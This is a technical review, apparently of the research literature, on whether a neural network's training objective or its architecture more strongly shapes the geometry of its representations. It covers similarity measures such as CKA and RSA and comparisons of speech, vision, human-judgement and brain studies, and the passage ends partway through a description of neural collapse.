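# How training objectives and architectures shape the geometry of neural representations

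## What does the claim say, and how is the shape of a representation measured?

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer is made of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for a given input. The list of activations at one layer is the network's representation of that input, also called an embedding. A list of 512 numbers is a point in 512-dimensional space, so a set of inputs becomes a set of points, some of which are close together, far apart, in clusters or along lines. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe this arrangement for populations of neurons in the brain, and the same description fits artificial networks.

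Architecture and training objective could both shape the geometry of a representation. The architecture is the fixed structure that engineers choose before training, including the type of layer, the number of layers and units, and the connections. The training objective is what training rewards, defined by a formula for the error, called the loss, and the targets it uses, such as labels. A widespread claim holds that the objective matters more. Chung, Belinkov and Glass (2020) compared nine speech models in *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* and concluded, "The objective has a higher impact on representation similarity than model architecture."

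The claim matters to anyone who uses clusters and directions in a network to infer what it has learned. If the objective determines the geometry, a cluster found in one network should also appear in a differently built network trained on the same task, but if the architecture does, the cluster may be a by-product of the design.

### Four images

Suppose a network must classify a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square by shape. Colour is nuisance variation, a difference between inputs that does not matter for the task. Here are three representations that a layer might produce, in which every activation is +1 or −1.

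| Image | Shape-only | Colour-only | Shape and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Red square | −1 | 1 | (−1, 1) |
| Blue circle | 1 | −1 | (1, −1) |
| Blue square | −1 | −1 | (−1, −1) |

In the shape-only representation, the two circles share one point and the two squares share another. The shape-and-colour representation puts the four images at the corners of a square. A network could name the shape without error from either representation, so we can't infer the geometry from correct answers alone. Kriegeskorte and Kievit make the same point with ten invented geometries for two categories of items. In several of them, a straight boundary separates the categories, but the items may form a single cloud, two clusters in which every item is distinct, or two clusters in which the items are indistinguishable.

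These cases differ in their tables of distances between items. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) describe such a table as a record of which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it de-emphasises. The distance between the red circle and the blue circle is 0 in the shape-only representation and 2 in the shape-and-colour representation, where it equals the distance between the red circle and the red square.

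### Three versions of the claim

The claim that the objective shapes the geometry can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

According to the clustering version of the claim, the training objective determines which inputs are represented close together, whatever the type of network. A network trained on shape labels would group circles together, while one trained on colour labels would group red images together.

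The invariance version is the stronger claim that the objective determines which differences disappear from the representation. A representation with ±3 for shape and ±1 for colour has two clear clusters, one for each shape, but the red and blue images are still separated within each cluster. This network satisfies the clustering version but not the invariance version, because the colour difference has shrunk without disappearing.

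The agreement version of the claim is that two networks with the same objective and different architectures should be more alike than two networks with the same architecture and different objectives. Chung and colleagues tested this version. It requires a score for how alike two representations are, but a high score doesn't show what they have in common. For example, two networks could agree because both discard colour or because both keep it.

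### What counts as the objective

All three versions depend on where one draws the line around the word "objective", and the line is less obvious than it looks. Contrastive learning shows why. A contrastive loss pulls the representations of paired inputs together and pushes those of other inputs, the negatives, apart. SimCLR, a widely used method of this kind for images, makes its pairs by augmentation: it alters each image twice at random (by cropping it or shifting its colours, for example) and treats the two altered copies, or views, as a pair. Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, give its loss for a pair of views i and j as

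loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(vᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(vᵢ, vₖ)/τ) ]

where v is the network's output for a view, sim is the cosine of the angle between two outputs, τ is a constant called the temperature, and the sum runs over all views in the batch other than i. The loss is small when the two members of a pair point the same way and everything else points elsewhere.

This formula contains no term for shape or colour. Suppose the batch consists of the four images. If the augmentation changes only the colour, the two circles form a pair and so do the two squares. The loss is then lowest when both circles map to one point and both squares map to the opposite point, which is the shape-only representation. If the augmentation instead turns circles into squares and keeps the colour, the two red images form one pair and the two blue images the other, and the colour-only representation has the lowest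 loss. The formula, the images and the network are the same in both cases, so the difference in geometry comes from the augmentation alone.

This report counts labels, the choice of negatives and augmentations as part of the objective, because together with the formula they determine what training rewards. Chung and colleagues lean toward the same view. Some of their contrastive speech models drew negatives from the same recording as the target and others drew them across speakers, and they remark that one could regard this choice as part of the objective. This convention makes the claim easier to defend. A reader who reserves "objective" for the formula and treats augmentations as data preparation would attribute the result to the data instead in many of the contrastive cases.

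Some cases are hard to classify under any convention. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared four image classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k (photographs in 1,000 object categories) with four of the same architectures trained on Places365 (scenes). They treat this as a change of training data with the objective held fixed, because all eight networks are classifiers. But the labels changed along with the photographs, so under the broader definition the objective changed too, and the comparison cannot show how much of the effect came from the photographs and how much from the labels.

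### Three ways to score similarity

Unit 17 in one network need not correspond to unit 17 in another, and the two layers may have different numbers of units. Researchers therefore usually compare relations among inputs instead of individual activations. For each network, they measure how similar its representations of each pair of inputs are, then check whether the two sets of similarities match.

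Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, turned this idea into the score that most of the literature uses, centred kernel alignment or CKA. Write the representation of n inputs as a matrix X with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract from each column its mean. Do the same for the second network to get Y. The product XXᵀ is then an n-by-n table whose entry for inputs i and j is the dot product of their representations. Linear CKA multiplies the two tables entry by entry, sums the result, and divides by the size of each table:

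CKA(X, Y) = sum(XXᵀ ∘ YYᵀ) / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ∘ is the entry-by-entry product and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The second form gives the same number from dot products between units, which takes less computation when there are many inputs. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The four images are few enough to do by hand. In the shape-only representation the dot product is 1 for two images of the same shape and −1 otherwise, so the table has 16 entries of size 1 and its norm is √16 = 4. In the shape-and-colour representation an image has a dot product of 2 with itself, −2 with the image that differs in both respects, and 0 with the other two. Each row contributes 4 + 4 to the sum of squares, and the norm is √32. Multiplying the tables entry by entry gives 2 + 2 = 4 in each row and 16 in total. Hence

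CKA = 16 / (4 × √32) ≈ 0.71

When we compare the shape-only representation with the colour-only one, every row of the product contains two 1s and two −1s. The entries therefore sum to 0, and the CKA is 0.

CKA ignores rotation, including reflections and any reordering of the units, because rotating all the points together does not change their dot products. It also ignores uniform scaling, because multiplying all activations by the same number cancels in the division. Kornblith and colleagues defend this choice partly on the basis of how networks learn. With the usual random starting weights, rotating the activations does not change the distribution of training trajectories, whereas applying an arbitrary linear map does.

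CKA responds to unequal stretching. If a representation has activations ±a for shape and ±b for colour, its CKA with the shape-only representation is a² / √(a⁴ + b⁴). For the lopsided representation with a = 3 and b = 1, that is 9/√82, or 0.99. Yet this representation keeps all the colour information, and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the representation) would easily recover it. So a high CKA is much stronger evidence for the clustering version of the claim than for the invariance version. *Representation Biases* (2026) reports such imbalances in several types of network, which represent some features much more strongly than others depending on factors including the feature's complexity and its prevalence in the data. It warns that this can distort comparisons between models and brains.

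A score that ignores every invertible linear map, such as canonical correlation analysis, avoids the weighting. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, such a score gives the same value for any two full-rank representations, whatever their geometry. They also observe that networks trained from different random starts vary most along similar directions, so how much a representation varies along each direction is information worth keeping.

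Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. Following Kriegeskorte and Kievit, one picks a layer or brain region and records its response to each stimulus, computes the distance between every two responses, and correlates the resulting list of distances with the list from another system:

RSA(X, Y) = ρ(d(X), d(Y))

where d(X) is the list of n(n−1)/2 distances and ρ is usually Spearman's rank correlation. With ranks, only the order of the distances matters. Any change that keeps the order leaves the score alone, even one that doubles the long distances and barely moves the short ones. The choice of distance decides what else drops out. Euclidean distance makes the score blind to rotation and uniform scaling, while the popular correlation distance removes the overall level of activation.

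Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap discards still more. For each input i, let A(i) be the set of its k nearest neighbours in one representation and B(i) the set in the other. The score, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, define it, is the average share of neighbours in common:

overlap(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Any transformation that leaves each point's k neighbours in place leaves the score unchanged, including one that moves whole clusters further apart.

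The three measures rank the example representations in the same order and disagree about the values. The RSA column uses Euclidean distance.

| Shape-only compared with | Linear CKA | RSA | Neighbour overlap, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-only | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Shape and colour, equal weight | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 (ties broken at random) |
| Shape and colour, weights 3 and 1 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 1 |

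The overlap in the middle row is sensitive to small changes in weighting. Raising the weight of shape by a tenth makes each image's nearest neighbour the other image of the same shape, so the overlap becomes 1. If the weight of colour is raised by a tenth instead, the overlap is 0. CKA moves only between 0.77 and 0.64. A score of 0.7 on one measure therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed score on another. Raw scores also need a baseline, since Gröger and colleagues show that even unrelated representations can score well above zero.

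The same tools can test the clustering and invariance versions directly. Grigg and colleagues measured the CKA between a layer's representation and the class labels, which rises as the layer groups images more by class. To test invariance, they randomly altered every test image twice and measured the CKA between the layer's representations of the two altered sets. A layer that discards the alterations scores 1. The alterations must be random because CKA ignores sign changes. If the researchers had swapped red and blue in every image, a layer that represents colour would only have changed the sign of some activations, so it would have looked invariant.

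All these scores depend on the set of inputs. On the two red images alone, the shape-only and the shape-and-colour representations have a CKA of 1, because colour no longer varies. Ciernik and colleagues studied this dependence by computing the CKA of every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 sets of images, then correlating the scores from one set with those from another. They call this correlation similarity consistency. It is high when, for example, the pairs of models that are most similar on photographs of flowers are also the most similar on satellite images. A family of models can be very consistent in this sense without its members being much alike, so the title of their paper makes a different claim from the similar-sounding title of Chung and colleagues' paper.

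### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test changes one factor and holds everything else fixed. For the four images, we could use a convolutional network, whose units each respond to a small patch of the image, and a transformer, in which all patches exchange information. We would train each once on shape labels and once on colour labels, with the same images, number of parameters and training procedure. The four resulting networks form six pairs, of which two share the objective, two share the architecture and two share neither. If the agreement version is right, the pairs that share the objective should score highest. Repeating each training run from new random weights shows how closely two networks with the same architecture and objective agree, which is the natural ceiling for the other scores.

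Even with a complete grid, there is no common unit for comparing the size of a change in objective with that of a change in architecture. Swapping shape labels for colour labels is a drastic change, while making a convolutional network slightly deeper is a small one, so comparing the two would be biased from the outset towards finding that the objective matters more. Any result is therefore about the particular objectives and architectures in the grid.

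Chung and colleagues came close to this design. They trained all nine of their models on the same 960 hours of read speech, for the same number of passes, with representations of 512 numbers. The models were trained to predict a coming moment of sound, to pick the true one from among false ones (the contrastive objective), or to fill in masked stretches. The study doesn't cover every combination of objective and architecture, because some objectives rule out some architectures. A network that predicts the future can't receive it as input, so it processes the recording in one direction, whereas the masked models process it in both. The team built two-way versions of one future-predicting model by training a forward and a backward network separately and joining their outputs. They had no one-way masked model to complete the comparison, and only the contrastive models included a convolutional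 network.

Other researchers have varied one factor at a time rather than testing combinations. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, assembled one set of 19 networks with varied architectures that all classify ImageNet photographs, and another of nine copies of one convolutional architecture, ResNet-50, trained on different tasks, including contrastive learning, detecting rotations and solving jigsaw puzzles. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4* (2024) used the Taskonomy networks, which share an architecture, training images and optimisation method but differ in task, because most earlier comparisons had let several factors vary at once. In speech, *Efficient Training of Self-Supervised Speech Foundation Models on a Compute Budget* (2024) combined different objectives with the same building blocks and described such a comparison as new to the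 literature, although Chung and colleagues had done much of it on a smaller scale four years earlier.

Controls can also isolate the effect of training itself. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016) compared a trained object classifier with a network of the same architecture but random weights, whose geometry was not shaped by any objective. A network trained to recognise scenes showed the effect of the task, and networks trained on randomly assigned labels or on noise showed the effect of the training procedure.

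Keeping the architecture and the images fixed does not always isolate the effect of the objective either. Grigg and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on the small image collection CIFAR-10, some with labels and some with SimCLR. The SimCLR networks trained for 1,300 passes through the data in batches of 4,096 images, while the labelled ones trained for 300 passes in batches of 8,192. The augmentations also differed. Under the broad definition, the augmentations are part of the objective, but the number of passes and the batch size are not, and both could have contributed to any differences they found.

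Most of the evidence comes from models that companies and universities have already published, and these seldom cover every combination of objective, data and architecture. Each developer chooses components that suit one another. An image-text objective needs captions, for example, and a classifier needs labelled images. The 64 models studied by Ciernik and colleagues show how closely these factors can be linked. All the models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories, are supervised classifiers. Only image-text models were trained on the very largest collections, and no image-text model was trained on either version of ImageNet. Twelve of the 14 image-text models are transformers. Any contrast between image-text models and classifiers in this set is therefore also a contrast between data sources and, to some degree, between architectures.

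Ciernik and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the objective from other factors by choosing six reference models that cover three kinds of objective (image-text, self-supervised and supervised) in two architectures of matched type and size. This controls for architecture but not for data, since SimCLR was trained on ImageNet-1k and its transformer counterpart, DINOv2, on a separate collection of 142 million images. The gap may be serious, because training data may affect the similarity between models more than architecture or objective does. As evidence for this, Ciernik and colleagues cite *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024), which reports controlled comparisons among 224 models.

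## What happens when the objective and the architecture are varied separately?

The 2020 speech study by Chung and colleagues is still one of the cleanest tests of the agreement version of the claim, because they trained every model themselves on the same recordings. Most later studies have used models that others had already published.

### Nine speech models

The nine models used transformer, convolutional and recurrent layers. Recurrent layers process a recording one moment at a time and keep a running memory. The table gives the number of models for each combination.

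| Objective | Recurrent, one-way | Recurrent, two-way | Transformer, one-way | Transformer, two-way | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict future sound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Fill in masked sound | – | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| Contrastive | 2 | – | – | – | 1 |

Chung and colleagues ran two further collections of recordings through all nine models and compared each pair of models using linear CKA and a form of canonical correlation analysis. On both collections and both measures, models with the same objective were always more alike than models with different objectives. For example, the one-way recurrent network that predicts future sound was closer to a transformer with the same objective than to a one-way contrastive network with the same recurrent layers. Canonical correlation is largely insensitive to how strongly a representation weights each direction, so a difference in weighting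 is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The future-predicting and masked models were also more similar to each other than to the contrastive models. Both have to reproduce the sound itself, and their loss is the distance between the predicted and the true sound. The contrastive models only have to pick out the true sound from a set of candidates.

Architecture still had an effect among models with the same objective. The direction of reading mattered more than the type of layer. A one-way recurrent network was closer to a one-way transformer than to a two-way recurrent network. But direction is hard to classify as purely architectural, because the backward half of a two-way future-predicting model has to predict earlier sound from later sound, which is a different task.

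The study did not repeat any training runs from new random weights, so it has no measure of how similar two runs of the same model would be. The closest substitute is a comparison with models that Chung and colleagues retrained on about 2,000 to 6,000 hours of different recordings. The future-predicting network retrained on 6,000 hours had a CKA of 0.92 with the original, while the contrastive network with negatives from mixed speakers had a CKA of 0.84. Contrastive representations therefore depended more on the data than the others did.

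### Changing only the negatives

The two recurrent contrastive models have the same architecture, recordings and loss formula, and differ in only one part of the objective, the negatives. These are the incorrect candidates that each model must tell apart from the true upcoming sound. One model's negatives all come from the same recording as the true sound, so they have the same voice and the speaker's identity doesn't help. The other model's negatives also include sounds from other people's recordings, many of which it can rule out by voice.

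To see what this did to the representations, Chung and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the speaker of a recording (out of 259) and the speech sound at each moment (out of 42). They tested each model at 15 points during its training and correlated its loss with the probes' errors. A high correlation means the probe improved as the model got better at its own task.

| Model | Loss and speech-sound error, r | Loss and speaker error, r | Final speech-sound error | Final speaker error |
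|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict future sound | 0.99 | 0.95 | 33.2% | 8.6% |
| Fill in masked sound | 0.89 | 0.85 | 33.0% | 8.9% |
| Contrastive, mixed speakers | 0.64 | 0.76 | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| Contrastive, same recording | 0.68 | −0.07 | 32.8% | 40.6% |

When negatives came from mixed speakers, the representation became more informative about the speaker as the loss fell (r = 0.76), but there was no such relation when they came from the same recording (r = −0.07). These correlations are less precise than they look, because the 15 points come from a single training run and neighbouring points resemble each other. The final error rates, which differ by a factor of almost five, are firmer evidence.

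The objective has a large effect here, but it does not make the representation invariant to speaker. The probe still named the right speaker for about 59% of recordings, whereas random guessing among 259 speakers would be right less than 1% of the time. Chung and colleagues write that the model does not learn speaker information, which is a stronger claim than their own figure supports. Training on 6,000 hours of speech lowered the speech-sound error to 28.1% but left the speaker error at 40.5%.

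The choice of negatives also affected the similarity scores more than the type of layer did. The recurrent network trained with negatives from the same recording was more similar to the convolutional network trained with the same kind of negatives than to the recurrent network trained with negatives from mixed speakers. If the objective is defined only by its formula, then the two recurrent networks had the same objective and architecture but learned quite different representations.

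### Similarity consistency

Nine small speech models can't show whether the pattern holds for the large vision models that people actually use. Ciernik and colleagues looked at 64 of these, but they asked a different question from Chung and colleagues. They measured similarity consistency, which is about whether resemblances carry over from one set of images to another. The 64 models form 2,016 pairs, so each dataset A yields a list s(A) of 2,016 CKA scores, computed from at most 10,000 images. With the pairs in the same order for a second dataset B, the consistency is the Pearson correlation r between the two lists:

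consistency(A, B) = r(s(A), s(B))

The 23 datasets form 253 pairs, and each pair yields one correlation. Across all models, the mean correlation was 0.756 with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the ranking of model pairs by similarity carries over from one dataset to another fairly well but far from perfectly. To study one kind of model, Ciernik and colleagues correlated only the similarity scores for pairs of models of that kind. They could also compare two kinds by using pairs with one model from each.

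Two invented groups of three models each show how far consistency and similarity can come apart.

| Pair | CKA on flowers | CKA on satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A and C | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| B and C | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P and Q | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| P and R | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Q and R | 0.90 | 0.92 |

Models A, B and C have little in common, but their consistency is 1 because their scores on the two datasets rise and fall together. The consistency of models P, Q and R is −1, even though they are nearly interchangeable on both datasets, because the tiny differences between their scores reverse from one dataset to the other.

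The real models show a milder version of the same split. Image-text models, which learn to match photographs with captions, had the highest CKA scores among themselves. Self-supervised models were less alike but had the highest consistency. Supervised classifiers were the least consistent group, and many looked similar to each other on photographs of pets but dissimilar on ImageNet. Consistency was lowest overall between image-text models and supervised classifiers.

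Ciernik and colleagues suggest that captions and class labels tie a representation to particular categories, so that it behaves differently on images outside them. They also offer two more mundane explanations. They took the self-supervised representations from a layer that may lie further from the model's training task, and the self-supervised models were trained on tasks as different as solving jigsaw puzzles and filling in hidden parts of a picture. The invented example shows why this variety could matter. Small shifts between datasets hardly affect the correlation when a group's CKA scores are widely spread, but they can affect it a lot when the scores are bunched together, as they may be for image-text models.

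Architecture had little effect on consistency. Transformers and convolutional networks were about equally consistent, and pairs that mixed the two were slightly less so. When Ciernik and colleagues drew maps that placed similar models close together, the image-text models and most of the self-supervised ones formed separate clusters, while architecture and size produced no obvious clusters. These maps bear more directly on the agreement version of the claim than the consistency scores do, but they provide only a visual check, with no numerical measure.

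The main pattern held when the team replaced CKA with representational similarity analysis. When they used a version of CKA that focuses on close neighbours, the objective was still the main influence, but classifiers were now more consistent with one another than image-text models were.

### Objective or training data?

None of the 14 image-text models in this set were trained on ImageNet, so the effect of the objective is hard to separate from the effect of the data. Their training data also overlaps, since nine of them were trained on LAION datasets or on a merged dataset that includes one. The strong resemblance among image-text models could therefore come from learning with captions, from the kind of photographs that people post with captions, or from both.

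The comparison between self-supervised models and classifiers is more reliable, because 16 self-supervised models and 21 classifiers were all trained on ImageNet-1k. But Ciernik and colleagues grouped the models by objective in one analysis and by data in another, so the consistency scores for the two objectives still include models with other training data. Their argument that data is not the main cause is indirect. Models trained on ImageNet-21k had low consistency with models trained on the larger collections, but the ImageNet-1k models, which were trained with several objectives, did not.

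As a further check, Ciernik and colleagues compared each of the six reference models, or anchors, with all the models of a given objective on every dataset, and computed the consistency of the resulting scores. The pattern was much the same for both architectures, so architecture is unlikely to be driving the main result.

Surprisingly, every anchor in the check was most consistent with the self-supervised models under linear CKA, even when the anchor was a classifier or an image-text model. If a shared objective kept resemblances steady, each anchor should have been most consistent with its own group. The result better fits the idea that self-supervised models have a varied but stable set of resemblances to other models.

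The four classifiers trained on scenes were more consistent with one another than the same four architectures trained on ImageNet-1k. But four models form only six pairs, so each correlation is based on six numbers.

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two models from scratch with the same transformer architecture, on the same 10 million images, for 20 passes each. One was CLIP, an image-text model with a contrastive loss, and the other was DINO, a self-supervised model that learns from altered views of the same image. Their linear probe scores on ImageNet were almost the same, at 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO.

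The geometry still differed. The team searched for pairs of images that one model placed close together (cosine similarity above 0.8) and the other placed far apart (below 0.5). CLIP tended to place images close together if they showed the same kind of object or the same written text, while DINO tended to do so if they had similar colours or style. Because the team looked only for pairs on which the models differed, the pairs show how the models differ but not how often.

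Two small experiments measured the difference. For images of different letters and digits, the average cosine similarity was 0.71 in CLIP and 0.88 in DINO, so CLIP kept the symbols further apart. For simple patterns such as grids and dots, DINO kept the images slightly further apart (0.48, compared with 0.50 in CLIP). The result for letters and digits is fairly convincing, but the difference for patterns is too small to be strong evidence.

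Probes on finer categories gave similar results. CLIP reached 74.7% on makes of car against 54.1% for DINO, though DINO was slightly ahead on flowers. These results are good evidence that the objective can change which images lie close together when the architecture and the photographs stay the same. They don't isolate the effect of the loss formula, because CLIP also learned from captions. Liu and colleagues replaced CLIP's formula with another that also uses captions. A question-answering system scored 40.8% with the new version and 41.4% with the original, so having captions may matter more than the exact formula. But that test measured performance, and two models that perform equally well can have different geometries.

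### Reading finger angles from frozen networks

Shkolnikov (2026) tested how architecture and training affect how well a linear probe can predict a physical quantity, the bend of each finger in a photograph of a hand. He froze 14 published models and fitted a probe to each on 6,400 photographs, then tested it on another 1,600. The score is R², the share of the variation in the finger angles that the probe predicts, averaged over the five fingers.

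| Network | Type | Training | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-L | Transformer | Labels, ImageNet-1k | 0.379 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | Labels, ImageNet-1k | 0.405 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | Labels, larger ImageNet | 0.455 |
| DINOv2, base size | Transformer | Self-supervised | 0.482 |
| DINOv2, large size | Transformer | Self-supervised | 0.523 |
| SigLIP, base size | Transformer | Image-text | 0.479 |
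| SigLIP, large size | Transformer | Image-text | 0.550 |
| CLIP, large size | Transformer | Image-text | 0.551 |
| DINOv3, large size | Transformer | Self-supervised | 0.556 |

The top two rows compare architectures. Trained on the same labelled photographs, the convolutional network beat the transformer by 0.026, despite having fewer parameters (198 million against 304 million). Both scored about 0.15 below the best self-supervised and image-text models. Shkolnikov concludes that the training objective determines accuracy more than architecture does.

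The comparison between architectures is reasonable, although it uses only one network of each type. The comparison between objectives also varies the data, since the best models did not train on ImageNet-1k. Training ConvNeXt on a larger version of ImageNet raised its score by 0.050, which is about a third of its gap to the leading group and almost twice the difference between the architectures. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap would persist if all the models trained on the same images.

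The conclusion about architecture also depends on excluding model size. The large version of SigLIP beat the base version by 0.071, and the large version of DINOv2 beat its base version by 0.041. Depth and width are part of the architecture, and here they made a bigger difference than the choice between convolution and attention.

The ranking of models also changed with the task. DINOv3 scored 0.607 on the direction a head is turned, while SigLIP 2, the best model on fingers, scored 0.455. All the models scored about 0.70 on the rotation of rigid objects, with no significant differences. Shkolnikov also chose the probe's settings using the test photographs, which tends to inflate scores, though a stricter form of cross-validation left the ranking unchanged.

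Shkolnikov compared the representations of eight models using linear CKA. SigLIP 2 and CLIP had a CKA of 0.41, yet their probes were almost equally accurate (0.559 and 0.551). DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a CKA of 0.88 but differed more in accuracy. Over all 28 pairs, Shkolnikov found no correlation between two models' CKA and how close their probe accuracies were, although a sample this small could miss a moderate correlation.

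A linear probe for five angles needs only a few directions out of about a thousand, and it can select and stretch any of them. Two representations with very different distances among their points can therefore give the same R². The hand-pose scores measure which information a linear probe can extract, which reveals less about the geometry than the arrangement of clusters does.

The CKA scores also include a counterexample to the claim that models trained with similar objectives have similar representations. CLIP and SigLIP are both large transformers that learn by matching images to captions, but their CKA was only 0.52, compared with 0.70 for SigLIP and DINOv2, which trains without captions. This seems to contradict Ciernik and colleagues' finding that image-text models are the most alike. However, the two studies used different images, and Shkolnikov's photographs of hands cover a very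 narrow range. Shkolnikov also took each representation from the layer where the finger probe worked best, usually well before the output.

### Agreement with human judgements

Another line of work compares each network with people. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) uses 1.46 million answers to a task in which a person sees three images and picks the odd one out. The network's choice is the image left over after pairing the two whose representations have the highest cosine similarity. Guessing would match people a third of the time, and the best possible score is about 67% because people disagree with each other.

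This study varied the objective and the architecture separately. One set of networks had the same architecture, ResNet-50, and the same ImageNet photographs but different losses. Another set of 16 networks had the same loss but different architectures. The table shows some of the scores.

| What varies | Network | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss (all ResNet-50) | Cosine softmax | 52.8% |
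| | Standard softmax | 50.9% |
| | Label smoothing | 45.8% |
| Self-supervised task (all ResNet-50) | MoCo-v2, contrastive | 47.9% |
| | SimCLR, contrastive | 47.3% |
| | Barlow Twins, no negatives | 42.4% |
| | Jigsaw puzzles | 39.6% |
| Architecture (all standard softmax) | NASNet-L | 51.7% |
| | ResNet-50 | 51.0% |
| | Inception-V1 | 50.4% |

The standard softmax loss turns the network's outputs into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the correct class. Label smoothing changes only the target, setting the correct class's probability slightly below 1, and it lowered agreement with people by five points. NASNet-L and Inception-V1 have very different designs and ImageNet accuracies of 80.8% and 73.6%, but they agree with people almost equally often. The same pattern appeared in two smaller datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

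Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that architecture has essentially no effect on this kind of agreement, but their controlled evidence comes from 16 architectures that are all convolutional. One of the study's transformers trained on ImageNet-1k reached only 42.0% with a standard softmax loss. A different team trained it with a different procedure, so the study doesn't establish whether the architecture or the procedure caused the nine-point gap.

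Among the self-supervised models, contrastive ones matched human judgments more closely than those trained without negatives, even though the latter did better on ImageNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this as a sign that contrasting positive pairs with negatives helps. But the networks come from several projects that chose their own augmentations and length of training, and these differences may also have contributed to the result.

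Training data mattered about as much as the choice of classification loss. One transformer (ViT-B/32) rose from 37.5% to 44.7% when it was trained on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k. As in the hand-pose study, the larger dataset has both more photographs and more categories, so switching to it changes the classification task as well as the data.

Muttenthaler and colleagues then stretched and rotated each representation to fit people's choices, and tested the result on images not used in the fitting. The scores rose and the differences between losses shrank. Cosine softmax reached 56.7%, and a loss with a penalty on large outputs rose from 47.7% to 54.2%. Much of the effect of these losses therefore came from how strongly the network weighted each feature, as in the example where shape counts for 3 and colour for 1, and the features that people care about were largely present in both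 networks.

According to the review *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), Muttenthaler and colleagues followed up by learning such a transformation while also preserving each image's relations to its close neighbours. The new representations agreed better with human judgements and did better on several vision tasks. Human judgements in effect served as an additional objective, which changed the geometry without changing the underlying network.

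### Agreement with the brain

Neuroscientists had been comparing architectures for longer, by testing how well networks account for brain activity. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with activity in people's inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, as they viewed 62 images. All nine did well after the researchers trained them and fitted a weighted combination of their features to the brain data. Because fitting reweights each network's features, this result can hide differences in the networks' original geometry.

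In related work, Conwell and colleagues compared 224 models. According to *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), very different architectures matched the brain about equally well, and the most consistent influence was the variety of a network's "visual diet", meaning the images it trained on. Differences that architecture doesn't explain may therefore come from the training images rather than the objective. These results concern how well networks match the brain, which is not what Chung and colleagues measured, and two networks can match a brain equally well and still differ from each other.

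*Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) compared networks with the same architecture but different objectives and training data. Their intermediate layers were arranged very differently, even when the networks predicted brain activity about equally well. CLIP's layers lined up in order with the stages of the visual system, while those of networks trained to classify or segment images did not. Architecture can't explain these differences because it was held constant, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the objective from those of the data.

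Some later experiments have separated these factors further. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) trained models from scratch on different kinds and amounts of images (everyday human scenes, satellite pictures or biological images), then compared them with brain recordings. Training from scratch allows a direct study of how the training images matter, which published models don't allow.

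The loss and the augmentations usually change together, but *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* separated them by training one architecture, AlexNet, on ImageNet in three ways: with a contrastive loss and its usual strong augmentations, with labels and mild augmentations, and with labels and the strong augmentations. The contrastive network predicted activity in the mouse's visual areas better than the networks trained with labels. Using the strong augmentations with labels did not improve predictions, so the augmentations alone can't explain the advantage. This is one of the few comparisons that change only the learning signal and keep the architecture, images and augmentations the same, but it covers a single, fairly old architecture.

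Evidence also suggests that similarity to the brain is a poor way to detect the effect of an objective. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner split the representations of many networks into separate dimensions and measured how often each one appeared in other networks. Some dimensions were shared across different architectures, tasks and training data, and the dimensions that best matched the human brain were among them. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. A change of objective could therefore alter most of a representation while barely changing its similarity to the brain.

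## Why do different networks trained on class labels form the same clusters?

Comparisons of speech and vision models show that networks with the same objective often have similar representations, but they don't explain why. For classifiers trained on labels, there is an explanation, part of which has been proved mathematically. It concerns the last layer before the output, where each image has a representation h. The network gives class k a score, wₖ·h + bₖ, where wₖ is a list of weights for that class and bₖ is a constant called the bias. It then picks the class with the highest score.

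### Neural collapse

Engineers often keep training a classifier after it labels every training image correctly, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to the last layer during this phase. They trained three convolutional architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets for 300 or 350 passes, with equally many training images in each class. In all 21 combinations the last layer moved towards the same arrangement, which they named neural collapse. It has four properties:

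- The representations of all the training images in a class converge on one point, the class mean.
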